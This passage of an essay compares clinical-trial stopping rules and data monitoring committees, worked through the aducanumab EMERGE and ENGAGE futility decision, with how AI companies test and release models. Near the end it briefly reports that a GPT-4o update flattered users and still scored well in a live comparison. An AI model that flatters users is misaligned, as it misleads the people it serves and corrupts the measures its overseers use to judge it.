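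However, Bassler and colleagues' comparison probably overstates the bias. If ten research teams run the same trial of the same drug and the two with the luckiest results stop early, the other eight will have unluckier results than average. The gap between the two groups will then be larger than the gap between the stopped trials and the drug's true effect. When Bassler and colleagues compared the stopped trials with all the trials, including the stopped ones, the ratio moved from 0.71 to 0.85, and the number of questions without a significant benefit fell from 39 to 16.

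Later work by some of the same researchers narrows the disagreement. Walter, Guyatt and colleagues showed that combining all the trials of a treatment can give an essentially unbiased estimate of its effect, even if some of those trials had stopping rules. They still warned that the interim results of a trial that stops early may be quite misleading. Stopping rules can therefore have little effect on the combined evidence even when the first result is badly exaggerated, so a doctor who has only that result has more reason to worry than one who can wait for more trials.

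The E20 draft recommends that sponsors use estimates that correct for early stopping and report two results, one from the interim analysis and one that includes the data that arrived while they were preparing to stop the trial. An AI company could similarly retest a model on new questions after deciding to release it. The second score will usually be lower because the first was partly due to luck.

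### Aducanumab

In the aducanumab trials, the committee followed a futility rule whose assumptions turned out wrong. Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients in each. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 18 months, and doctors rated their decline on an 18-point scale.

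Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues (2022) describe the trials' futility rule in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease*. When about half the patients had had time to finish, statisticians would calculate the *conditional power* for each dose in each trial. This is the chance that the final result will be significant, given the results so far and an assumption about the patients still to come. Biogen would consider the trials futile if all of these chances were below 20%.

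The calculation applied the average effect across both trials to the patients still to come. This would have worked well if the trials had been getting similar results, but at the interim analysis, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. The average was close to zero, so the forecast for EMERGE assumed that its good results would largely disappear. All the chances of success fell below 20%. The independent committee recommended stopping, and Biogen (2019) announced on 21 March that it was ending both trials.

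Statisticians later repeated the calculation, using each trial's own results to predict how its remaining patients would do. The high dose's chance of success was 59% in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE. Under that method, the trials would not have met the futility rule. In October 2019, Biogen reversed course and announced that it would apply for approval, according to the Alzheimer's news site Alzforum.

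The final data included everything the trials had collected before the announcement, about 65% more observations than the interim analysis. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points (p = 0.012), while in ENGAGE the high-dose group declined 2% more than the placebo group.

Biogen's explanation is that the treatment changed during the trials. In March 2017 it raised the target dose for people with a particular gene variant, about two-thirds of the participants, from 6 to 10 milligrams per kilogram. ENGAGE had enrolled about 200 more patients than EMERGE by then, so fewer of its patients could benefit from the higher dose. The increase also undermined the rule's assumption that later patients would respond like earlier ones. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption was checked at the time and that both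 should have been.

It is still unclear whether stopping was a mistake. Many of the researchers worked for Biogen, which wanted to sell the drug, and the dose explanation came after the disappointing result. Even if a drug does nothing, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of two trials will show a significant benefit. The interim analysis didn't make such a false positive more likely, since it could stop the trials only for futility. But stopping reduced the information the trials produced, because only 55% of the patients completed the study. The FDA approved aducanumab in 2021 because it reduced amyloid, without settling whether it helped patients, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

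The committee could have recommended continuing without increasing the risk of a false positive. The change of dose also gave it a valid reason to override the gate, because the change was a specific fact that anyone could check. The case suggests that whoever writes a rule should list its assumptions, and that the committee should check them before acting on the result. It doesn't show that committees should trust their instincts over a rule.

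### What a release process can borrow

AI companies could adopt several parts of this system directly. A bank that compares two fraud models on live traffic can choose a spending function before the comparison starts and look at the results as often as it likes. When a frontier company fixes its tests and the number of attempts, it can also write down which facts would justify departing from the rule, as a trial's sponsor does, so that a reason first thought of in launch week would stand out.

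The difference between stopping for futility and stopping for benefit also helps in deciding which overrides to allow. At a quality gate, engineers can safely ignore a rule for dropping weak candidates early, as long as each candidate must still pass the final test on all its results. They can also keep testing a candidate that has already passed. The dangerous override is to declare that a candidate has passed when it hasn't. For a capability threshold, it is to declare that a model is safely below the threshold before the tests have established this.

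A trial committee's independence is harder for an AI company to copy. A company's own advisory group usually works for the people who will decide on the launch, and those people can see the test results as they arrive. A trial's sponsor doesn't see the interim results, so it can't argue with the committee about a disappointing one. An AI company could come closer to this arrangement by letting outside evaluators withhold the test questions and early results from it until they have made a recommendation. The developers would then lose information that helps them fix the model, so this would suit a final test better than routine ones.

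Even so, a committee for AI releases would have worse evidence than a medical one. Trials assign patients to the drug or the placebo at random, so any large difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. A live comparison of two chatbots can also assign users at random, but tests of dangerous abilities have no comparable control group, because nobody can give a new model to a random half of the world and compare the number of cyberattacks in each half.

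Medical researchers can also usually agree on one main outcome, such as death. OpenAI's GPT-4o update that flattered users did well in a live comparison because users liked it. A stricter significance test would not have helped, because the effect was real but the company was measuring the wrong outcome. For a general-purpose model, people often disagree mainly about which outcome matters most, and no stopping boundary can settle that.

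A drug also normally stays the same throughout a trial. Aducanumab shows how hard results are to interpret when just the dose changes, and AI developers routinely change much more. They may retrain a model, rewrite its instructions and add safeguards between tests. The earlier results are then for a different product, so a company can't simply add them to the later ones. It has to freeze the candidate for the final tests or start counting again after each change.

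A data monitoring committee can work with only advisory power partly because an outside regulator will check the result. A sponsor that rejects its committee's advice must still persuade the regulator before it can sell the drug, and the regulator can compare the results with the original plan and ask who saw which data and when. By contrast, under the laws that California, New York and the EU have passed, a frontier company must explain its decision but doesn't need approval to release a model.
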